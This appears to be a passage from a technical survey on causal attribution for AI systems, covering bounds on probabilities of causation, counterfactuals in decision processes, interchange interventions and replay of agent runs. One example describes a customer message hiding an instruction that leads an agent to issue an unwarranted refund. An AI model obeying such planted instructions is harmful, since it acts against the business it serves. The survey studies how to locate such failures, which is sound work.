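In the email trial a = b = 0.5, so PNS lies between 0 and 0.5. The customers fall into four types: those who always return the order, those who never do, those who return it only if emailed, and those who return it only if not emailed. PNS is the share who return it only if emailed, written here as p. Half of all customers return the order when emailed, so the share who always return it is 0.5 − p. Half also return it when not emailed, so the share who return it only then is also p. The remaining 0.5 − p never return it. Any p from 0 to 0.5 fits the trial. The model Y = U has p = 0, and Y = X xor U has p = 0.5.

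In a randomised trial, PN, the probability that the email was necessary for a particular return, is PNS divided by a. Here that gives 2p, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

The gap between the two bounds on PNS equals the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b, so it is widest when a and b are both one half, as with a fair coin. If 95 per cent of customers returned the order when emailed and 5 per cent when not, PNS would be between 0.90 and 0.95, and PN would be at least 0.947. The gap disappears when one of the four numbers is 0, for example if nobody returned an order without an email. Such cases are among the rare exceptions that the hierarchy theorem allows.

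These bounds also apply to the earlier example of Joe, whose insecticide raises Glenn's chance of a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. Chockler and Halpern put the probability that the spraying caused Glenn's cold at one third, which is only the lower bound on PN, (0.3 − 0.2)/0.3. The upper bound is 1, because the spray might protect everyone who would otherwise have caught a cold and cause colds in a different 30 per cent of people. A cold costs $300, so the expected damage from the spraying could be anything from $100 to $300.

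Courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubled the risk. Tian and Pearl point out that this rule is conservative because, although doubling the risk guarantees that PN is at least 0.5, PN can also exceed 0.5 when the risk has risen by less.

Combining an experiment with ordinary records can settle a question that neither settles alone. Suppose that before the trial, staff chose half of the customers to email, and every customer, emailed or not, returned the order. The trial shows that only half of all customers return an order when nobody emails them. The customers who weren't emailed already account for that half, so none of the emailed customers would have returned the order without an email, and PN for them is exactly 1. This reasoning requires the trial and the records to cover the same kind of customer.

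PN measures but-for causation, which is not always the same as actual causation. Suzy's throw was an actual cause of the bottle breaking, but its PN was 0 because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, every but-for cause that involves a single variable is an actual cause, so a lower bound on PN is also a lower bound on the probability of actual causation. An upper bound on PN may not be an upper bound on that probability.

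### Bounds over every model with the same diagram

The four types of customer correspond to the four functions from X to Y, but U could also include a customer's mood, income and experience with earlier orders. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, prove that this extra detail makes no difference if the endogenous variables have finitely many values. For any causal diagram, a family of "canonical" models with finite exogenous variables can reproduce every counterfactual distribution that any model with that diagram can produce.

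Each exogenous variable needs only enough values to select a function for every endogenous variable in its group, where a group is a set of variables linked by shared hidden influences. In the email trial, a coin that affects nothing else decides X, so Y is in a group of its own and U needs four values. Zhang and colleagues also consider a diagram of three binary variables in which Z affects X, X affects Y, and hidden influences link all three. Z has two possible values, and X and Y each have four possible functions, so each exogenous variable needs 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 values.

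An investigator can then bound the counterfactual probability by optimisation. The unknowns are the probabilities of the exogenous values and the functions those values select. The bounds are the largest and smallest values of the counterfactual probability among all choices of the unknowns that reproduce the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that these bounds are tight. They also provide a sampling method that approximates the bounds, because computing them exactly can take exponential time.

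The same method can in principle bound the probability of actual causation, including in cases of pre-emption. Whether an event satisfies the modified definition depends only on the actual values of the endogenous variables and a finite list of counterfactuals about them. For Suzy's throw, one such counterfactual is whether the bottle would survive if she did not throw and Billy's rock did not hit it.

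The theorem means that someone who reasons with a fixed signature can be wrong about the exogenous variables without leaving out any possible counterfactual distribution, as long as their epistemic state covers all the canonical models. But the theorem requires a diagram, which lists the endogenous variables and also restricts which of them can affect which others and which can share hidden influences. An investigator who is unsure of the diagram has to repeat the calculation for each candidate diagram and keep the lowest and highest results.

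Knowing more about the causal structure can narrow the bounds. Tian and Pearl's formulas assume nothing about it beyond consistency with the data, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens them using incomplete causal knowledge. Suppose half the customers in the email trial are new. New customers return 90 per cent of orders when emailed and 10 per cent when not, and for existing customers the figures are reversed. PNS is then between 0.8 and 0.9 for new customers and between 0 and 0.1 for existing ones. Averaged over the two groups, it is between 0.4 and 0.5, so PN for an emailed return is between 0.8 and 1. Without a variable for whether a customer is new, the same trial gave 0 to 1, so bounds are tight only relative to a particular signature.

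### What an extra assumption buys

An assumption about the equations can narrow the range to a single number. The best-known such assumption is monotonicity, under which X never prevents Y. In the email example, it means that no customer returns an order *because* the agent did not email. Tian and Pearl prove that PNS is then exactly a − b, which equals δ for sending the email. For a single cause with nothing between it and the outcome, the degree of blame therefore also equals δ. In the trial, a − b = 0, so under monotonicity the email caused none of the returns.

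The trial alone cannot show whether monotonicity is true, because its results fit both Y = U, which satisfies monotonicity, and Y = X xor U, which violates it. Other data can refute it. Tian and Pearl show that under monotonicity the outcome cannot be more common in ordinary records than when everyone gets X. In the staff's records every customer returned the order, but in the trial only half of the emailed customers did, so the email must have prevented some returns. The figures for existing customers show this more directly.

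*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops precise estimators of the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency. The estimators assume either monotonicity or conditional independence, and according to the paper, either assumption may fail in practice.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) uses two other assumptions. One is counterfactual stability, which the Gumbel-max method also satisfies. The other is "counterfactual monotonicity", which differs from Tian and Pearl's condition. Under this assumption, seeing an outcome cannot make that outcome less likely in the counterfactual case than it would otherwise be, and an outcome that could have happened but didn't cannot become more likely.

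Here is what each assumption implies for a customer who got an email and returned the order, with only the trial as evidence:

| Assumption | Probability that the email was a but-for cause |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| Tian and Pearl's monotonicity | 0 |
| Counterfactual stability | 0 |
| Counterfactual monotonicity | 0 to 0.5 |
| A new random draw, as in Beckers's nondeterministic models | 0.5 |

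Stability gives 0 because removing the email makes neither outcome more likely, so the customer would still have returned the order. Stability excludes the xor model before anyone examines the orders. All the numbers in the table come from the same data, so an investigator who reports only one is relying mostly on an assumption.

### Sequences of decisions

AI agents usually make many decisions in a row, and small uncertainties about each step can add up. Researchers often represent such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each time t the system is in a state S_t, the agent takes an action A_t, and the next state depends on both and on chance. Lally and colleagues write this as a causal model:

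- S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t)
- A_t = π(S_t)

Here f describes the environment and π is the agent's policy. Knowing the probability of every next state does not determine f, because many functions can produce those probabilities. In a small world with 16 states and 4 actions, U_t selects among 16⁶⁴ functions, or about 10⁷⁷. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the exact bounds in this setting, so nobody has to search through these functions.

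In the smallest example from Lally and colleagues, an agent in state 0 can move to states 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moves to state 1. From state 1, it would have moved to state 0 with probability 0.4 or state 2 with probability 0.6. Given the observed move, and without further assumptions, each of these two probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1. Gumbel-max gives 0.35 for state 0 and 0.65 for state 2. Lally and colleagues object that state 2 should not become more likely when the agent could have moved there and didn't. Under counterfactual monotonicity neither probability can rise, and they must add up to 1, so they stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

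In larger simulations, the randomness of the environment affected the width of the bounds more than the assumptions did. In one task, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding a dangerous square. In a less random version, the average width of the bounds was 0.10 with no assumptions and 0.08 with both. In a more random version, the widths were 0.65 and 0.55.

Lally and colleagues then looked for the policy with the best guaranteed result across all the causal models that fit. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, its average worst-case reward was 1,660, compared with −85 for a policy chosen with Gumbel-max. This measure favors their method, which chooses policies by their worst case, and the Gumbel-max policy sometimes had a higher average reward. Still, the size of the difference shows how much can depend on an unchecked causal model.

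The transition probabilities usually come from limited data. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extend the bounds to cover this uncertainty too. In one experiment, they took 100 paths of an agent that often acted badly on the grid and bounded the total reward a better policy would have earned in the same circumstances. The better policy's true average reward is 333.

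| Simulated paths used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities known | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More data shrink the gap towards 138 but cannot take it any lower. The remaining gap comes from not knowing the function f.

The 2026 paper also proposes a counterpart to actual causes for this setting, which is the smallest number of action changes that would have raised the expected reward to a chosen level in every model that fits the data. In one case the agent had walked into a fire. With one changed action it would usually have avoided the fire but never reached the goal, while with two it would have reached the goal on more than 60 per cent of counterfactual paths. The mistake we identify therefore depends on which better outcome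 we have in mind. Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed.

Lally and colleagues call these sets of changes an analogue of actual causes, but the two can differ. AC3 requires only that no smaller part of a cause would meet the other conditions, so one outcome can have several actual causes of different sizes, whereas a search for the smallest number of changes finds only the smallest. An actual cause also concerns what would have happened on this occasion, not the expected result.

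When several agents act together, one option is to measure responsibility using only the second level. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two self-driving vehicles approaching a snowy junction. Neither brakes, so they crash. Had vehicle 1 braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2. For vehicle 2, the probability is 0.6.

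Mu and Najib average how much each vehicle's choice not to brake adds to the probability of a crash when the other vehicle brakes and when it doesn't. For vehicle 1, the increases are 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so its responsibility is 0.64. For vehicle 2, the increases are 0.08 and 0.4, so its responsibility is 0.24. Vehicle 1 is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work.

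These figures require no assumption about f, but they describe the vehicles' choices in general, not this particular crash. For this crash, the upper and lower bounds on PN are equal because a crash was certain if neither vehicle braked. Braking would have prevented it with probability 0.8 for vehicle 1 and 0.4 for vehicle 2.

### Preferences as evidence of causal beliefs

An agent's choices can also be evidence of what it believes about causes. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, suppose we know how an agent ranks all possible actions. An action can be an intervention, such as X ← 0, or a conditional plan, such as "if X = 1 and Y = 1, set X to 0; otherwise do nothing".

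Their main idea is that indifference can reveal a causal belief. Suppose a developer wants customers to keep their orders, but one customer got an email and returned the order. The developer compares two plans for that case. One undoes the email. The other undoes the email and also makes the customer keep the order. If the developer thinks undoing the email would be enough, the second plan adds nothing, so the developer is indifferent. If the developer thinks the customer would have returned the order anyway, the developer prefers the second plan. These preferences distinguish Y = X xor U from Y = U, which no experiment on X could do.

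Halpern and Piermont prove that an agent's ranking fits some acyclic causal model, with a probability for each context and a utility for each outcome, exactly when it satisfies five axioms. Informally, they are:

1. **Cancellation.** If two lists of actions involve the same interventions overall in every situation, the agent cannot consistently favour one list over the other.
2. **Model uniqueness.** In each context, the agent takes only one assignment of values to be possible.
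3. **Definiteness.** After any intervention, the agent treats every other variable as having some value.
4. **Centredness.** Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing.
5. **Recursivity.** The effects that the agent believes in do not form a cycle.

The model is unique if a stronger form of the third axiom holds, in which the preferences single out exactly one value for each variable after each intervention. The stronger form fails when the agent does not care which value a variable takes. For example, if a central bank cared only about inflation, its choices would not reveal how it thinks interest rates affect employment. Even when the stronger form holds, the model is unique only for contexts to which the agent gives positive probability.

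The result depends on a given signature, meaning the variables and their values, which the modeller supplies before asking for any preferences. The agent ranks only interventions on those variables. The second axiom also means that the preferences reveal a single model, with uncertainty only about the context, rather than the probability distribution over models that an epistemic state requires.

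Halpern and Piermont's remedy is to add an exogenous "switch" variable that selects the equation. They say it may not suit applications "where the set of variables is fixed beforehand", and conjecture that dropping the second axiom would directly allow uncertainty about the model. Halpern and colleagues cite the theorem as a foundation for their account of learning, in which an agent does assign probabilities to models. Until someone proves the conjecture, the theorem supports that account only if the switch is added.

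A log of decisions contains far less than the theorem requires. The email example has nine possible interventions on X and Y, including doing nothing. With two binary exogenous variables, it has 16 situations, so a complete ranking would cover 9¹⁶ plans, or nearly two quadrillion. A log records one choice per occasion. It also cannot show how an agent ranks plans that nobody can carry out, such as undoing an email after the customer has reacted to it. Finally, preferences are evidence of the agent's beliefs, which may be false.

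### Beliefs that an agent's own actions never contradict

False causal beliefs can last indefinitely if the agent never does anything that would expose them. Halpern and colleagues define this situation formally. A *steady state* is a set of beliefs μ together with an action a such that:

- a has the highest value of all available actions, given μ, counting what the agent expects to learn from it.
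- In every context that can occur, what the agent observes after doing a leaves its current probabilities over models unchanged.

An agent uses its own beliefs to decide what is best, but the true model determines what it observes. For example, a tribe that prays each morning to make the sun rise is in a steady state, because its members expect a utility of 9 from praying and 0 from not praying, and seeing the sun rise after they pray cannot change their beliefs.

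If the context never varies, an agent in a steady state chooses the action it believes is best for immediate utility, because it expects to learn nothing. If contexts are random, the agent may keep choosing an action with lower immediate utility because it thinks the results could be informative, even though under the true model they never are.

The tribe could learn which equation is correct by skipping a prayer, but the developers with the email trial can't learn this by varying X. Suppose they give Y = U a probability of 0.7 and Y = X xor U a probability of 0.3. Both models give every result a probability of 1/2, whether or not the agent sends an email, so no result ever changes these beliefs. The probability that an email caused a particular return stays at 0.3, and the degree of blame for sending it stays at 0.15.

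A trained policy can produce both kinds of ignorance. If the shopping agent emails every customer, its log contains no record of what customers do without an email. The developers can fix this by having the agent withhold some emails at random, which lets them learn b. The second problem would remain, and more randomisation cannot solve it.

### Equations that an investigator can query

The agent's own equation, A = π(S), differs from the unknown equations discussed so far, which describe the environment, because anyone who has the policy can run it on an input that never occurred. Suppose the shopping agent emails customers whose orders cost more than $100, and it emailed a customer who spent $120. An investigator can give the policy the same order at $80, see that it sends no email, and conclude without bounds or assumptions that the price was a cause of the email. Whether the email caused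 the customer to return the order still depends on the customer's equation, which the investigator cannot run.

The same approach helps with the two fraud-detection models described earlier, where the investigator could not tell from the logs whether the first model's flag caused the second to block a payment. The investigator can give the second model the same payment without the flag. If the model still blocks the payment, the flag was not a but-for cause.

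This works only if the investigator can reproduce the original decision. The policy must have the same parameters as it did then, so a company that has since retrained it would be testing a different equation. The investigator also needs every input that the policy used. If the second fraud model used a merchant's reputation and nobody recorded it, running the model again will not settle what it would have done. If the policy makes random choices, its stored random numbers count as inputs too. If Y in the email problem were the output of a program, the investigator could answer even that problem by setting X to 0, keeping the stored value of U and running the program again.

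Explaining one of a policy's decisions does not require writing out the whole equation. If the decision is based on 30 yes-or-no inputs, changing each input in turn takes 30 runs and finds every input that was a but-for cause on its own. Testing every pair takes another 435 runs. Writing out the whole equation this way would mean testing more than a billion combinations of inputs, which is too many to be feasible.

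An investigator with access to every agent in a multi-agent AI system can query each agent's equation. In the example of the snowy junction, these queries would show what made each vehicle's software decide not to brake, but not whether the tyres would have gripped the road.

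## Whether a learned system has a fixed set of variables

An investigator who queries a policy treats it as a single equation from inputs to a decision. To find out which events inside the system caused the decision, the investigator needs variables for those events. The designer of a gas grill chooses its parts and can list them. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters until its outputs are good, and nobody decides in advance what the network's parts will stand for.

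### Units and weights as a causal model

A neural network comes with an exact causal model. Its units, or neurons, form layers, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. The input is the context, every unit is an endogenous variable, and the trained weights appear in the equations. Anyone who has the network can intervene on any unit. Training changes the weights but not the units, so the fixed-signature assumption holds exactly.

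Few people want to know which units caused a decision, and experiments on units are easy to misread. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each offering two answers, and measured the gap between the answers' scores. Setting 12 influential neurons to zero reduced the gap by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But giving the influential neurons the values they had on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values hardly vary between questions.

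These neurons are like the oxygen in a forest fire. Whether they count as causes of the gap depends on whether they could realistically have had a value of zero, and we can't determine that from a list of units.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers therefore look for variables that summarise many units. They propose an algorithm, which is a small causal model, and test whether the network carries it out. For example, a network might receive four items and have to output whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" are both true or both false. One algorithm for this task computes L (whether the first two match) and R (whether the last two match), then checks whether L = R.

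An *interchange intervention* tests whether a particular group of units carries L:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (a, a, b, b). L and R are both true, so the output should be "true".
2. Run it on a source input, such as (a, c, b, b), where L is false, and record the activations of the chosen units.
3. Run the base input again with those units set to the recorded values.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's. With L false and R true, the algorithm outputs "false", and the network should too if these units carry L.

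*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. Because a network may spread one variable over many units, researchers often transform a layer's activations with an invertible function, swap some of the transformed values, and transform back. They call this function an alignment map and train it to maximize this accuracy. Most researchers use only linear maps.

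### How many mappings pass the test

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without the restriction to linear maps. They proved that a perfect alignment map exists between any network and any algorithm for its task if five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
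- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute what the algorithm would output and return activations that produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

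Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. On the matching task, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer of a small trained network than in earlier layers, which might suggest that the network stores L and R only in the earlier ones. With non-linear maps this difference disappeared. Non-linear maps also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

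In a second task, language models had to predict "Juana" as the next word after a text in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

The theorem does not guarantee that researchers can find the map from limited data. One of the three algorithms for the matching task never got much above 50 per cent, apparently because the map was too small. Simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, and for the largest language model a linear map came close to perfect only at the end of training. Requiring a linear map therefore helps to distinguish a trained network from a random one, but the requirement is itself an assumption about how networks store information.

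Simple alignment maps are not unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits, parts of the network that gave the right answers by themselves, and each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average. The researchers also tested two algorithms against the network and found 159 perfect mappings, some for each algorithm. None of these mappings transformed the activations first, so complex alignment maps cannot explain the result.

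As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one. But networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer possible explanations, so the problem may be smaller for language models than results from tiny single-task networks suggest.

Language models provide some evidence too. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small using thousands of combinations of settings from published tools. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their combined connections. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, and the statements differed in 73 per cent of pairs. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in early layers and the other placed it in late layers.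 The circuits still agreed more than random circuits of the same size did, and the study covered only one model and one task.

### Contradictory causes and multiple causes

If two mappings are equally good, they can give opposite verdicts about actual causes. Suppose a network flags a payment if the amount is unusual (A = 1) or the country is unusual (B = 1), and it flags a payment for which both are true. Here are two algorithms for this task:

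- **Amount first:** P = A, Q = B ∧ ¬P, and the network flags the payment if P or Q is 1.
- **Country first:** P = B, Q = A ∧ ¬P, and the network flags the payment if P or Q is 1.

Both algorithms have the structure of the five-variable rock-throwing model. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the amount but not the country is the cause in the first algorithm, and the reverse is true in the second.

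If the network meets the five assumptions of Sutter and colleagues, each algorithm has a perfect alignment map. An experiment on the network would not settle whether the amount or the country was the cause. To show that it was the amount, an investigator uses the first map to perform an interchange intervention, running the network on a payment whose only unusual feature is its country and giving Q the value it had in the actual run. The network does not flag the payment. The corresponding experiment with the second map also succeeds, and appears to show that the country was the cause.

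Verdicts that use only inputs and outputs do not depend on which map the investigator chooses. The network would still have flagged the payment if just the amount or just the country had been normal, so neither was a but-for cause.

At the level of units, non-uniqueness usually means that there are several causes, which is not a contradiction. In a second study, Yavuz gave three small language models questions that take two steps to answer. For one question, the model had to get from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and set them to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, this changed the model's preferred answer from the final one to the intermediate one, such as from Scar to Simba. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

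Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Both can be actual causes, just as two shots can each be a cause of death when it takes both to kill. Under AC3, the full group of 12 is not an actual cause if a smaller subset is enough. In the largest of the three models, four neurons were enough for the *Lion King* question. Yavuz did not search for causes outside the chosen groups, and identified the separate subsets from the model's scores without checking the text it would write.

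### A run of an agent as a causal model

The steps of a language-model agent are easier to identify, because they appear in its log. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) represents a run with four kinds of variable. The state s_k is the agent's full input at step k, including its instructions, the available tools and the message history. The action a_k is a random draw from the language model's distribution for that state. The observation o_k is what a tool returns. The outcome y is a score between 0 and 1.

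Shah defines five interventions on a step:

- Draw the action again from the same model in the same state.
- Force a particular action.
- Replace the tool's result.
- Edit the message history.
- Switch to a different model from that step on.

After the intervention, the agent continues freely. Shah repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original result.

Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Shah wants to identify the decision, since the tool call only carried it out.

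Redrawing one action is not enough to identify the decisive step, because it also gives every later step another chance to go differently, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing the action still makes a statistically clear difference, and calls this the point of commitment. In an artificial three-step model, the method found the decisive middle step.

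When a failure requires two mistakes, Shah uses Shapley values, which average how much a step adds to the probability of failure across all combinations of the other steps. In a test where two of three steps had to go wrong, the values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Their sum was 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. These tests show the estimates are accurate for known models. Shah's demonstrations on agents used simulated tools, so they don't cover tools with real side effects.

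*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) tested the point-of-commitment rule on an artificial four-step run. Step 2 retrieves information, step 4 acts on it correctly 90 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, and steps 1 and 3 do nothing. The outcome depends equally on steps 2 and 4. When later steps get new random draws, step 1 always has the same measured effect as step 2. When later steps keep their original draws, steps 1 and 3 have no measured effect.

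Shah's rule gave step 4 in all 60 simulated runs, while choosing the step with the largest effect under the original draws gave step 2 in 52 of them. When step 4 acts correctly on the information, both steps are but-for causes of the exact outcome, so both are also causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

When step 4 does the opposite, the retrieval seems to have no effect even with the original draws, because its direct effect and its effect through step 4 cancel out. The retrieval is still an actual cause because, as with Suzy's throw, the outcome depends on it when we hold the other route fixed. Mahale measures a step's direct effect the same way, by keeping all the later steps as they were.

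### Actions that should have happened

A log lists what agents did, so a model built only from the log has no variable for a warning that nobody sent. *AUDITA* represents each message between agents as a variable that can be present or absent, and does the same for each required action that never happened, such as a supervisor's command to halt a robot. It uses a register of duties to determine which missing actions to include. Without the register, the list would have no clear limit, since almost anyone could have sent a warning.

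The method has three steps:

1. It rules out messages whose intended effect never contributed to the outcome. This removes pre-empted commands before any counterfactual test.
2. It applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the rest and grades each cause by its degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k counts the other events in the cause and any that the witness holds fixed.
3. It reruns the system with the cause changed, and keeps the cause only if this makes the bad outcome sufficiently less likely.

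The developers tested it on teams of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems, with deliberately added faults. They measured how far each method's responsibility scores were from the correct ones:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Change one step at a time | 0.408 |
| AUDITA without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
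| AUDITA without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

The third row shows that grading causes did not by itself improve on changing one step at a time. The improvement came from accounting for duties, which also factored into the correct scores. With the smallest language model, Shapley values were more accurate than AUDITA.

AUDITA made no errors on simulated robot accidents. It assigned no blame in 300 accidents that had no culprit, while language-model judges assigned blame in all of them. The perfect result is less surprising because the developers computed the correct scores by rerunning the same simulated system.

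Verdicts of culpability depend heavily on the register of duties. When the developers changed only the standard for judging duties, the causes stayed the same but the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. AUDITA also requires that agents communicate through recorded messages and that the system can repeat a run exactly. Exact repetition is hard to achieve with a hosted language model. Mahale cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at a temperature of zero produced 80 different answers, because the server processed them alongside varying numbers of other requests.

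### When the counterfactual run has different steps

Changing one step can change how many steps follow it. A shopping agent that finds its chosen item out of stock may search again, ask the customer or call in a second agent. The new run then contains events with no counterpart in the original, and some of the original events never happen. If the agent never reaches the payment step, [A2 ← out-of-stock item](payment = card) has no clear truth value. The same problem affects witnesses, because holding the payment at its actual value requires the new run to include a payment.

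AUDITA solves half of this problem. If one of the original messages is not sent in the new run, its variable has the value "absent". But a message that appears only in the new run has no variable, unless someone had a duty to send it.

Some researchers keep the later events fixed. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a chatbot's replies and then replays the user's original messages. The conversation therefore keeps the same number of turns, but a user who read a different reply might have asked a different question or left. The problem is greater with several agents. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that one agent's action often affects the result through other agents' later responses.

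One way to give every run the same variables is to pad it to a fixed number of steps, N, and let each step have the value "nothing". This works formally if N is large enough and every step's range includes every possible action. But the same position may have a different role in each run. Suppose the shopping agent reads a help page before buying an item:

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
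|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Read help page | Look up item | Choose item | Pay |
| Step 1 ← look up item | Look up item | Choose item | Pay | Nothing |
| The same, with step 4 held at its actual value | Look up item | Choose item | Pay | Pay |

In the last row, the customer pays twice. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, reading the help page was therefore an actual cause of the customer paying only once. This absurd result arises only because step 4 represents a payment in one run and an unused position in the other.

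Coarser variables avoid this error. The investigator can use one variable for whether the agent read the help page, one for the item it chose and one for the number of payments. These all have values in every run, whatever its length. Skipping the help page leaves the other variables unchanged, so reading it no longer counts as a cause of the single payment.

A coarse variable can combine runs that differ in important ways. "Asked the customer" could mean one clear question or ten confusing ones, so setting this variable to 1 may not have a definite result, just as raising total cholesterol does not. Coarse variables can also hide the order of events, which may be needed to tell which of two errors took effect first.

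The simplest method is to compare only the outcomes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the general formula:

effect of event e = U(actual run) − U(run without e)

Here U measures how well the run achieved its goal. The investigator deletes or replaces e and lets the agent continue, without needing to match the later steps to those in the original run. For example, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from a search agent's results and reruns everything from that point.

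In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) also compare outcomes. They try three replacements for a step in a failed run and count the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. They found repairs for 42.7 per cent of 1,299 failed runs, but in three of their four sets of tasks they predicted the results of the changes instead of rerunning the agent.

Comparing outcomes is enough for the but-for test and for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ, neither of which involves later steps. Identifying causes in cases of pre-emption requires holding later variables fixed, and comparing outcomes doesn't provide any.

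| Method | What all runs share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pad to a fixed length | A variable for each position | A position can have different roles in different runs |
| Use coarser variables | A variable for each part of the task | Important differences and the order of events can disappear |
| Compare outcomes only | The outcome | It cannot identify which of two possible causes pre-empted the other |

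For most questions about a failed task, coarser variables seem best, as long as they capture the order of events when that order matters. Comparing outcomes is safer when nobody can say which later steps correspond to each other.

Even the steps in a log depend partly on design choices. Bonagiri and colleagues had agents write separate, labelled steps so that the researchers could intervene on them. On mathematics problems, this reduced the agent's initial accuracy from 88.1 to 75.0 per cent, so creating convenient variables somewhat changed the system being studied.

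### Retraining and replacing the model

Whether a new version of a system has the same variables depends on the level of description. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent and its environment with the same kind of equations as a Markov decision process, plus one for the reward. The agent's equation is A_t = f_A(S_t, U_t), where A_t is the action, S_t is the state and U_t is hidden influences. If the agent still receives the same kinds of state and chooses from the same actions, retraining the model or replacing it with another company's changes only f_A, even if the old and new networks have nothing in common inside.

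If the variables are a network's units, retraining changes the equations, but switching to a network of a different size changes the signature. Variables that researchers found by mapping may not remain even after retraining. Sutter and colleagues needed complex maps early in training and could use simpler ones later, so a linear map fitted to the final network might not identify the same variable in an earlier version. Researchers would have to test the mapping again after each round of training.

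A new version can also change the range of the actions. Suppose the old shopping agent only placed or cancelled orders, while the new one also asks the customer questions. If the shop's software would have delivered a question from the old agent, an investigator can add "ask" to that agent's range, because the old policy just never chose that action. If the software had no way to deliver questions, the new version changed the environment as well, and asking was not a real alternative for the old agent.

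Shah's fifth intervention, switching models partway through a run, raises the same issue. It replaces one equation with another rather than with a constant. The choice of model, like a policy's parameters, can be a cause only if it has its own endogenous variable. The states and actions must also make sense for both models.

### Bounded tasks with a fixed interface

The case for a fixed signature is strongest when programmers have specified what the system can receive and do. For example, a payment agent may have a fixed list of tools, a deadline and a final balance that anyone can check. The variables then come from the interface and exist whichever policy is in control. Nobody has to interpret the network's units, and differences in the number of steps matter less because the deadline and the balance apply to every run.

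Sharma (2026) studied a system of this kind in *CausalLoss-Fin*. In each simulated case, an agent with 11 tools handles one order while four financial systems exchange messages that may arrive late, twice or not at all. The simulation can repeat a case exactly with one message restored. Runs may differ in length because the agent can check a payment more than once, but the messages and the final loss are defined in every run.

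This let Sharma compare four policies using the same variables. Message faults accounted for 75 per cent of one policy's losses and none of another's. Here, changing the policy changed only an equation. However, the policies were simple programs, and Sharma did not test language models.

A model with a fixed interface can still lack a relevant variable. Sharma also tested a method that could intervene only on the agent's actions. In 365 cases where Sharma had planted message faults that caused the loss, this method attributed the loss to the agent every time, for a total of $114,383. In one case, the agent never learned that a customer had paid because a message was lost. According to the method, the agent should have shipped the goods immediately, even though it had no evidence of payment. The variables were the same in every run, but none of them could represent the message faults.

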